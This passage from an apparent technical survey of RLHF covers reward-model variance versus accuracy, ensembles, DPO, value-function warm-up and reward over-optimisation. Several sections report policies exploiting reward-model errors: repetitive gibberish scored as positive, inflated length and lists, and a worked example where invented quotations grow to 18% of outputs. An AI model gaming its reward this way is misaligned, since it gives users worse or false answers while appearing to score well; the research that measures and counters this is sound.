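Both reward models rank the answers perfectly. For policy 1, the reward variance is 0.010 with reward model A and 0.203 with B. Policy 1 almost never writes the best answer, and A gives the other two almost the same score, so policy 1 learns little from A. For policy 2, the variance is about 0.25 with either reward model.

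Razin and colleagues prove that the time to raise the reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. For policy 1, this bound is about 2.7 times as high with reward model A as with B. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. These last two proofs assume that every answer has its own adjustable parameter and that training uses exact gradients, neither of which is true of a language model.

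To test the idea on real networks, they trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, varying how many of the comparisons used the policy's own answers. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human preferences and as the true reward. For a sixth reward model, they divided ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept its rankings perfect but reduced the variance of its scores.

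The perfectly accurate but compressed reward model improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation for variance alone fell to 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy, and to 0.26 when that policy's SFT data came from the same source as the reward model's training data. Each figure comes from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy still mattered over longer runs, because the true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and could eventually fall.

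Malik and colleagues found that the Llama-based reward models were good at best-of-16 selection and poor at PPO. The published results fit two explanations. The reward models may have given Tulu's answers similar scores in roughly the right order, or PPO may have over-optimised against them. Choosing the best of 16 answers changes the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, while PPO can move the policy much further, to answers that the reward model may judge badly.

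### Results from unrelated models

A reward model and a policy can be well matched in reward variance without sharing a starting model. Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train six policies, and the table shows how much the true reward rose. The two reward models in the first two columns come from the same team.

| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Tulu 2 8B (from Llama 3) | Gemma 2B |
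| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SFT | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

All 24 combinations of policy and reward model raised the true reward, including those in which the two came from different families and used different tokenizers. Each of the four Llama policies did best with a reward model descended from Llama. This may reflect a benefit from sharing a starting model, or the reward model built from Llama 3.2 3B may just be better than the others. It was also the best for Pythia 2.8B, which isn't related to it, and its lead over the Gemma 2 2B reward model was 0.027 for Pythia and between −0.002 and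 0.024 for the Llama policies. ArmoRM, the measure of true reward, was built from Llama 3, which could also have helped the Llama-based reward models.

POLAR is a clearer counterexample to any rule that the reward model and the policy must come from the same model family. Dou and colleagues built it from InternLM models and used it to train a Llama 3.1 policy with PPO. That policy improved by an average of 9.0% across 20 benchmarks and scored 6.7% higher than the same Llama model trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model from another developer. POLAR also relies on reference answers, which may make it less dependent on a match with the policy.

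The two networks don't have to match in size either. OpenAI trained reward models with up to 175 billion parameters for InstructGPT before settling on a single one with 6 billion. The larger models had a lower loss on held-out comparisons but were unstable and took more compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Using a single reward model also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

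Together, these results weigh against a general rule that the reward model must share the policy's lineage. A developer with a successful recipe for training reward models can reasonably apply it to the policy's SFT checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues advise. Anyone using a ready-made reward model should test it with a short reinforcement learning run, whatever its benchmark score.

### Shared blind spots

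Meta's argument about knowledge also gives a reason against sharing a starting model. A reward model that shares the policy's knowledge probably shares many of its gaps and errors too. If both models learned the same wrong date in pre-training, the policy will state it and the reward model will score the answer as if it were correct. A reward model with different pre-training is more likely to catch the error.

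The most careful test of how much pre-training matters for such errors is *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers pre-trained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pre-trained model into a reward model five times with different seeds, making 25 reward models per size for each task.

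The 25 reward models performed similarly on familiar data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when choosing the best of many new answers. Two reward models from different pre-training runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model picked an answer, others from the same pre-training run tended to overrate it too, while those from different runs gave it significantly lower scores. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreements. After fine-tuning on the same comparisons, the reward models still made many errors, and which errors they made depended partly on the random seed used in pre-training.

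This suggests combining several reward models into an *ensemble*, so that the errors of one are diluted by the others. If five reward models have errors of equal variance and the correlation between any two errors is k, the error of their average has a variance of

(1 + 4k) / 5

times that of a single reward model. With independent errors, this is 20%. With k = 0.5 it is 60%, and with k = 0.9 it is 92%, which is scarcely worth the cost of running five networks. Changing the pre-training seed should help by lowering k.

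The reward models in an ensemble also need to share a zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss does not set one, so the median or minimum of five raw scores could be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Each ensemble in the comparison had five 3-billion-parameter reward models and chose among candidate summaries. A larger T5 reward model then judged each chosen summary against one from the SFT policy.

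| Reward model | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pre-training seeds | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same data as the reward models and could have shared their errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a separate Google model, as a judge. PaLM 2 rated responses obtained with both kinds of ensemble above those obtained with single reward models. The advantage of different pre-training seeds was statistically significant for summaries but not for a chat assistant. Under PPO, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pre-training.

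Even those ensembles shared errors. When PPO trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models scored these changes higher, so averaging their scores didn't help. The five had trained on the same comparisons, and changing the starting model can't correct an error that comes from the comparisons.

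This is only indirect evidence about whether the policy and the reward model should share a starting model, because Eisenstein and colleagues varied what the reward models shared with one another. Their policies were the public version of T5 and a small PaLM 2 model, so no policy came from the same pre-training run as its reward model. The policies still improved, which is further evidence that the two models don't need to come from the same run. They also still exploited the reward models' errors, so separate pre-training isn't enough to prevent this. A direct test would train copies of one policy against two equally accurate reward models, one from the policy's own pre-training run and one from another, and then ask people to judge the results.

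There is some evidence that reward models favour answers from language models related to their own base model. Malik and colleagues used reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen to rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models built from each base ranked answers from that base, or from others in its lineage, slightly higher than the other reward models did. The effect was statistically significant and held for reward models trained on different preference datasets.

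A reward model's preference for the policy's text may matter less during reinforcement learning than it first appears. If all the candidates come from one policy, GRPO removes any constant bonus for that policy's text when it subtracts the group's average reward. But if the bonus varies between answers, those differences remain and could favour the answers that most resemble the original checkpoint's.

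Developers who can train several reward models could combine one from the policy's model family with others from different families. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in far more than their random seeds, and their opposite leanings on words like "freedom" and "love" might partly cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues tested only T5 models, so how much such a mixture would help is unknown.

### One network in both roles

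DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes sharing to its limit by making the policy its own reward model. It scores each answer with the implicit reward from the formula behind POLAR, using the policy in training, π, in place of the best policy. The log Z(x) term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so the loss for a pair is

loss = − log σ( β log [ π(w | x) / ρ(w | x) ] − β log [ π(l | x) / ρ(l | x) ] )

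At the start of training, π and ρ are identical, so the implied rewards are equal and the loss is 0.69. Suppose ρ gives each of two answers a probability of 10%, and training moves the preferred one to 20% and the rejected one to 5%. The difference between the log-ratios is then 1.39. With β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.139, and the predicted chance that a person picks the preferred answer rises from 50% to 53.5%. An implied reward gap of 1 would require the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of about 22,000, but this change can be spread across hundreds of tokens, so the change per token can be small.

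DPO avoids the imbalance that Ziegler and colleagues blamed for the failure of their shared network, because it trains one network as both policy and reward model, with one loss and one dataset. But in its ordinary form, DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and no separate network scores the new answers that the policy begins to write. In the Tulu experiments, this did little harm on average, with DPO scoring 60.3, in the middle of the range for PPO with matched reward models. But a separate reward model gave better results on the summarising task in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

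Other systems keep a separate judging step but have the policy perform it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this for open-ended tasks when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. It first used SFT on preference data to give the model some skill at judging. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to a prompt and ranked them by comparing pairs against written criteria, some of which were meant to discourage answers that exploit the grading. Moonshot also kept training the judge on the policy's attempts at tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to tasks like creative writing. Kimi K2's benchmark scores reflect its whole training, so they don't measure how well this transfer worked.

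Training a model to judge can also make it a better policy. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model to pick the better of two responses, with existing preference labels as the correct answers. The model improved at judging and at answering questions on a wide range of tasks. The network produces text in both roles, so it doesn't need the second output layer that Ziegler and colleagues had to train on scarce labels. The result is good evidence that one network can fill both roles, but it provides little evidence about errors that the network makes in both.

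An outside check can catch some of those errors. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to reason about audio, with a copy of the policy's own weights as the judge. For each question, the policy writes K lines of reasoning and the judge compares them in pairs. The reward for line k is

R(k) = outcome(k) + α · average over j ≠ k of r(k, j)

The first term depends on the final answer, and the second averages the judge's comparisons of line k with the others, so training can distinguish between lines of reasoning that get the same outcome reward. *AudioRSI* sets α to 1, which gives the judge considerable influence. If both terms run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer whose reasoning wins every comparison gets the same reward as a correct answer whose reasoning loses every one. A smaller α would keep every correct answer ahead of every wrong one and still separate answers with the same outcome.

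## Starting reinforcement learning: the policy, the reference and the value function

PPO uses four networks, all of which start from trained weights. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement in NVIDIA's software for this kind of training. The policy and the frozen reference both start from the SFT model, and the value function starts from the reward model, which is the fourth network. The policy and reference share an architecture, as do the value function and reward model, so the software saves memory by running each pair in one job and swapping the weights in and out.

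The policy can already do the task fairly well when this stage begins, and the reference only has to stay fixed. The value function is the least prepared of the three, because no earlier stage trained it to predict future reward. Its errors can make a good policy worse from the first updates.

### The policy and its reference begin identical

With identical weights, π and ρ give every answer the same probability, so the log-ratio and the KL penalty are both zero at the first step. The penalty then grows slowly as the policy begins to move away from ρ. Suppose ρ gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. Moving the policy to 60/40 produces a KL divergence of 0.02, and moving it to 70/30 produces 0.08, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence. The penalty therefore barely restrains the earliest updates.

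How far the policy eventually moves is hard to predict from β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from ρ, which made them difficult to compare. In some experiments they instead chose a target distance and adjusted β during training:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises when the KL divergence between the policy and ρ is above its target and falls when it is below. The clip limits each change to 2%. The KL divergence is zero at the start, so e is −0.2 and β shrinks by 2% per update. It would halve in about 35 updates if the policy stayed near ρ. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing (KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

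### What the KL penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty three jobs. It keeps the policy's answers varied, it keeps them within the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and in the style tasks it also keeps them coherent and on topic. Splitting the penalty's average contribution to the reward into two terms shows where the variety comes from:

− β · average log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] = β · H(π) + β · average log ρ(y | x)

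H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The other term rewards answers that are likely under ρ. This helps keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, which were comparisons of ρ's answers. It also helps the policy keep writing ordinary prose, as ρ does.

To see what happens without the penalty, the researchers trained a policy to continue passages from novels, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. In every sample they printed, the policy continued the passage with the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave these continuations an average score of about +8, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive.

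They also tried keeping only the entropy term, with a target of 30 nats. Over a continuation of 24 tokens, that is about as much variety as choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each step. The continuations now differed from one another, but they were still gibberish and scored just as high, so the entropy term could not replace the term that keeps the policy close to ρ.

That term preserves fluency whether or not the reward is sensible. A coding error once reversed the reward while the policy was still being drawn towards natural language. The labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

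Some developers drop the penalty when a program checks the answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) sets β to zero for competition mathematics because a policy can't exploit a rule-based check the way it can exploit a learned reward model. Training then needs no reference policy, but it also loses a restraint on the policy if the value function is wrong.

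### Earlier abilities that the penalty doesn't protect

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. OpenAI's researchers called this an "alignment tax" because the lower scores give people a reason to prefer the unaligned model.

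In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raising β significantly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference instead of the starting policy gave similar results. The scores probably didn't fully recover because the penalty measures changes only in the answers the policy writes during training. The training prompts came from customers, who seldom asked for the kind of reading comprehension in DROP, so the policy could lose that skill with little increase in KL divergence.

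OpenAI therefore added the original next-token objective to the reinforcement learning objective:

average of R(x, y) + γ · average of log π(z)

Here z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pre-training data and γ sets its weight. For each small batch, the training program computed one gradient from the policy's scored answers and another from pre-training text, then added them. It used eight pieces of pre-training text for every answer, or about 2 million in a full run. OpenAI also included some pre-training text in the SFT that produced the starting policy, because it found that this helped PPO.

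The mixture reduced the drops in performance on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation were still lower than GPT-3's. It hardly changed how much the contractors liked the answers. OpenAI warned that the pre-training text could make unwanted behaviour more likely if the text contains it. One possible sign of this was that the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the mixture did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while InstructGPT models generally did better than GPT-3.

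The full reinforcement learning run for the largest model, including the mixture, took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

### Why the value function started from the reward model

A reward model and a value function look like almost the same network, since both take in text, output a number and have to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Copying the reward model gives the value function a trained output layer and a scale that roughly matches the rewards it will have to predict, both of which a copy of the policy would lack.

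Starting the value function from the reward model also affected the size of InstructGPT's reward model. The instability of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter reward models was a problem partly because it made them less suitable as starting points for value functions. In preliminary experiments, smaller reward models led to equally good policies, so even the 175-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 6-billion-parameter value function.

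Although the reward model and the value function resemble each other, they have learned different things. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary reward model gives its score only at the token that ends the answer. It isn't trained to give sensible scores before then. The value function has to predict, at every token, the reward the policy will earn by the time it finishes the answer. A half-written answer that would be poor if it ended there may still be on course to be excellent.

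### How a bad value function shortens answers

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance traced a failure of PPO to this difference. They were training Qwen2.5 32B to solve AIME problems with long chains of reasoning. The model had already learned from a few dozen examples to write out its reasoning before answering, and a program gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO, the responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell too. The program ignored the reasoning and did not reward short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

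PPO usually calculates these with *generalised advantage estimation*. Let V(t) be the value function's prediction at token t, and r(t) the reward there, which is zero until the answer ends. Then

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t + 1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + λ · δ(t + 1) + λ² · δ(t + 2) + …

Each δ measures how much the expected reward rose in one step. λ, usually 0.95, controls how much later steps count. No prediction follows the last token, so the final δ is the reward minus the last prediction.

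The copied reward model gave lower scores to earlier, less complete text. Its predictions therefore rose as the answer got longer, even when the policy's expected reward hadn't changed, and each rise added to the estimated advantage. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had a larger upward bias in their advantages.

Such a bias can reward stopping early. Suppose the policy gets half its long answers right, so the correct prediction throughout is 0, but the copied network predicts −0.8 after 100 tokens, rising steadily to −0.2 after 1,000. Answers that stop at token 100 are right only 30% of the time and earn −0.4 on average. The average advantage of stopping there should therefore be −0.4, but it is calculated as +0.4 because the network predicted −0.8. Continuing gets only about +0.01, because the prediction rises by less than 0.001 per token and λ makes distant steps count for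 little. PPO would then make the policy more likely to stop early, even though this makes its answers worse.

A policy with random weights has little learned behavior for this kind of error to destroy. Yuan and colleagues argue that aligning the value function with the policy matters more when the starting policy is stronger, because early mistakes can destroy the reasoning patterns it learned in earlier training.

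### Training the value function first

The simplest way to limit the damage from the value function's early errors is to delay the policy's training. When Wang and colleagues tested GRAM as a reward for PPO, they did this by updating only the value function for the first 30 steps. With 64 answers per step, it was trained on about 1,900 answers before the policy began to change. They didn't report a run without this warm-up, so its effect is unknown.

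Value pre-training is a longer version of the same idea. Yuan and colleagues froze the SFT policy, generated answers with it, and trained the value function to predict each answer's final reward. They then loaded this value function at the start of later runs. The prediction error fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the network adjusting to the range of the rewards. It then fell more slowly as the network learned which tokens lead to better answers. A short warm-up may achieve only the fast initial drop.

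After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pre-training run overfitted. With value pre-training, answer length no longer collapsed.

Yuan and colleagues also changed λ. When λ is 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The value function then learns mostly from its own later predictions, so it corrects early errors very slowly. Setting λ to 1 makes it learn directly from the final reward. The policy still benefits from a lower λ because its updates are more sensitive to noise. They therefore trained the value function with λ = 1 and the policy with a separate λ slightly below 1.

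In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined both changes with five others and trained the same Qwen model without SFT. They started the value function from a reward model and warmed it up for 50 steps. The table shows AIME accuracy in both studies. Their settings differed, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% | 5% |
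| Full method without value pre-training | Not reported | 11% |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4% | 33% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 60% |
| Comparison with no value function | 35.8% (GRPO) | 50% (DAPO) |

The best evidence for value pre-training comes from *VAPO*, which scored 60% with all seven of its changes and 11% without this one. Removing any other single change lowered the score less. Each score averages 32 attempts at every problem, and three runs of the full method all peaked at 60% to 61%, so the 49-point gap is unlikely to be luck.

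The first column is harder to interpret. The run without separate λ values has the same AIME and science scores as another run in which both networks used λ = 1. If they are the same run, the rise from 5.6% to 29.4% reflects a better λ for the value function as well as value pre-training.

A fixed λ for the policy also suits some answer lengths better than others. *VAPO* sets it according to the length l of the answer:

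λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 · l)

This gives a λ of 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weight of later steps fades over about 5% of the answer's length, which is 500 tokens for a 10,000-token answer. With λ fixed at 0.95, it fades over about 20 tokens at any length. Without this adjustment, accuracy was 45%.

### Doing without a value function

GRPO has no value function, so it avoids the problem of starting with a bad one. Its baseline is the group's average reward, which comes from the current policy's own answers and is roughly right from the first batch. But all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so when a single mistake ruins a long solution, GRPO also lowers the probability of the sound steps before it. With a good value function, those steps could get a different advantage from the mistake.

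The ByteDance results suggest that this finer feedback can help. With a limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, Yuan and colleagues' version of PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The advantage hardly extended beyond mathematics, the subject of most of the training data. PPO scored 48.8% on graduate-level science questions and 12.8% on programming contests, compared with 49.4% and 12.6% for GRPO.

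*VAPO*'s lead over DAPO, a method without a value function, is weaker evidence for value functions, because *VAPO* borrowed several techniques from methods without one. One of them, a looser upper limit in PPO's clip, added 14 points. *VAPO* also used a next-token loss on the policy's own correct answers, which added 6. Both studies come from largely the same team, and neither tests whether a well-prepared value function justifies its extra memory and tuning on other tasks.

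More of the 2026 projects described earlier used GRPO than PPO. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4, and the studies of tool permissions and customer support used it too. These projects are too few to show how common each method is across the industry, but they fit a trend that *VAPO* noted in 2025, when methods without a value function, such as GRPO, were becoming more popular for difficult reasoning tasks.

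### The same fault in control

In robotics and other control problems, developers often train a policy and its critic *offline*, from a fixed record of past behaviour, and then continue *online*, with the policy acting and learning from the results. Switching to online training can make a good policy worse if the critic's predictions are on the wrong scale.

This is a particular risk with offline training. The record doesn't show what would have happened after actions nobody tried, and a critic that overestimates their value will steer the policy towards them. Some methods therefore train the critic to be pessimistic, but this can also make the policy worse once the robot starts acting. Suppose a robot's usual grasp earns a reward of 10, but a pessimistic critic predicts only 2. The robot then tries a clumsier grasp that earns 5. The critic learns that this grasp is worth 5 while still valuing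 the usual one at 2, so the policy switches to the worse grasp. Performance recovers only when the critic has learned from enough new experience to correct its estimate for the usual grasp.

Here, as with the shortened answers, the critic undervalues what the policy already does well, so a worse alternative looks like an improvement. One remedy is to limit how pessimistic the critic can be. If the recorded grasps earned 7 on average, the critic shouldn't predict less than 7 for the recorded behavior, and the clumsy grasp worth 5 would no longer look better. *Cal-QL* (2023) takes this general approach, calibrating the critic during offline pre-training so that online fine-tuning starts from predictions on a realistic scale.

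## How errors pass from one stage to the next

A fault that is rare in the starting policy can become common in the final one. People compare only answers that some policy has written, so if the starting policy rarely gives a certain kind of answer, few comparisons include it. The reward model still scores such answers, but nobody has checked those scores. Reinforcement learning then makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, including any that the reward model has badly overrated.

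### From one answer in 100,000 to nearly one in five

Suppose that one in 100,000 answers from the reference policy ρ contains an invented quotation from an expert. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers to each of 33,207 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 answers in all. If ρ had written all of them, one to three would contain an invented quotation on average. With 133,000 answers, there is a 26% chance that none would.

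The reward model learns very little from one or two examples of an invented quotation. In a ranking of four answers, an answer with an invented quotation appears in three comparisons, but all three come from one person's judgement, and if that person doesn't check the quotation, the answer may win all three. The reward model could also overrate invented quotations even if its training data contained none, because answers with sources tend to win and a fake source looks like a real one. A test on held-out comparisons probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If the test had 3,000 pairs of answers from ρ, there would be a 94% chance that none contained an invented quotation.

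Now suppose that ordinary answers all score 0 and that an answer with an invented quotation scores 1, although it is really no better. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. With β = 0.1, the odds of an invented quotation become

new odds = 0.00001 × exp(1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.00001 × 22,000 = 0.22

Odds of 0.22 to 1 mean that about 18% of all outputs now contain an invented quotation. The result depends on the size of the overrating divided by β, and it changes very quickly:

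| Overrating divided by β | Odds multiplied by | Share of outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 148 | 0.15% |
| 7.5 | 1,800 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 18% |
| 12.5 | 268,000 | 73% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 97% |

A full point is a large error, but many developers use a smaller β. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and InstructGPT used 0.02. At 0.02, overrating an answer by 0.2 points gives an error-to-β ratio of 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.2-point error would raise the predicted chance that people choose the answer from 50% to 55%.

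These figures assume that invented quotations are really as good as ordinary answers. If they deserve a score of −1, overrating them by 1 point only raises them to the score of ordinary answers, and their frequency stays at one in 100,000. The reward model would have to overrate them by 2 points for their frequency to reach 18%.

In practice, training also tends to stop before it reaches the best policy. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning, so at the original rate it would have produced the invented quotation only two or three times, and the run might have ended before the behaviour took hold. When Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward on a task with a known reward function, their policies were still well below it after 2 million episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap. Training can more easily produce faults that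 grow in small steps. Every batch contains some answers that are slightly longer or more confident than average, so training can start to favour them from the first update.

### How far accuracy on the starting policy carries over

The example is a special case of a general bound. Let s(x, y) be the true quality of an answer and e = r − s the reward model's error. The average squared error on the trained policy's answers is

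Σ π(y | x) · e² = Σ ρ(y | x) · [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] · e² ≤ C · Σ ρ(y | x) · e²

where C is the largest value of π/ρ for any answer. A reward model that is accurate on ρ's answers is therefore also accurate on π's answers, provided that π makes no answer much more common than ρ did.

Choosing the best of n answers keeps C at or below n, however bad the reward model is. The reward model can pick an answer only if ρ has written it at least once in n attempts, and the chance of that is at most n times ρ(y | x). If the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on ρ's answers is 0.1 points, its typical error on the answers it picks from sets of 16 is at most √16 × 0.1, or 0.4 points. Picking from sets of 16 could also raise the rate of invented quotations from 1 in 100,000 answers to at most 16 in 100,000.

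Reinforcement learning has no such cap. In the worked example, C is about 18,000, and the same calculation bounds the typical error only at about 13.4 points. That bound is too loose to be useful, since a two-point lead already wins 88% of comparisons. A smaller β loosens it further, because C can be as large as exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.02, exp(Δ/β) is about 5 × 10²¹.

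A low KL divergence doesn't rule out this danger, because KL divergence is an average, while C is a maximum. Raising invented quotations to 18% of outputs requires a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats, below the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their style tasks. Choosing the best of 13 answers produces a slightly higher KL divergence, yet can't raise invented quotations above 13 in 100,000 outputs. This difference may help explain why the Llama-based reward models that Malik and colleagues tested worked well for picking among 16 answers from Tulu but poorly as rewards for PPO.

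For ordinary text the bound is far too pessimistic. A policy that makes each token of a 100-token answer one and a half times as likely multiplies that answer's probability by about 4 × 10¹⁷. Reward models remain useful even when the policy has moved this far because they generalise, scoring new answers sensibly when those answers resemble ones in the comparisons. Researchers have to measure how long this lasts.

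### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every policy throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As a policy learned to score well under a proxy, they could check its gold score at any point.

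The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best of n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they turn into losses. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 nats with a gain of 1.8 points, and the gain falls back to zero at 148 nats. Reducing b to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain there to 3.1 points. Small improvements in a reward model's robustness can therefore allow much more training before the gold score starts to fall.

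Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, about 6 nats, then found that it still held at 60,000 answers, about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, while training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

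Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. Then each extra point of proxy score brings an average gain in true quality of

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, half of each point gained in proxy reward is a real gain in quality. Noise of this kind reduces the gain in quality but never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better. They had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments.

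The gold reward model is also a limitation. It was built from GPT-3, like the proxies, so it may share errors with them that human judges would have caught. It also can't show where people's labels don't reflect what they want.

### Later tests of the curves

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons. These methods have no proxy score to track, so the researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

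Researchers disagree about what the KL penalty contributes. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. A larger penalty made the policy settle sooner, but at a given KL divergence it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, though training may take more steps to get there. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on their settings. Developers can count on the penalty to limit how far a policy moves, but not necessarily to produce a better policy at a given distance.

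A KL budget that works for one policy may not suit another. Gao and colleagues' policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The pattern was much less regular in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which trained Pythia models of three sizes with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy over-optimised severely at KL divergences that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion ones reached without immediate collapse. With an ordinary KL penalty, the largest policy trained stably and stayed close to its starting point.

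The KL budget should also depend on the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the height of the curve and the position of its peak must depend on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so it reframes the problem as choosing the KL budget K for a given M. The worked example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With 200,000 compared answers, behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 are likely to go untested. To keep such a behaviour below 1% of outputs when the reward model overrates it by one point, β has to be at least 0.13. Ten times as many answers would lower that minimum only to 0.10. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, since more comparisons should also make the overratings smaller.

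### When the reward model learns the wrong lesson correctly

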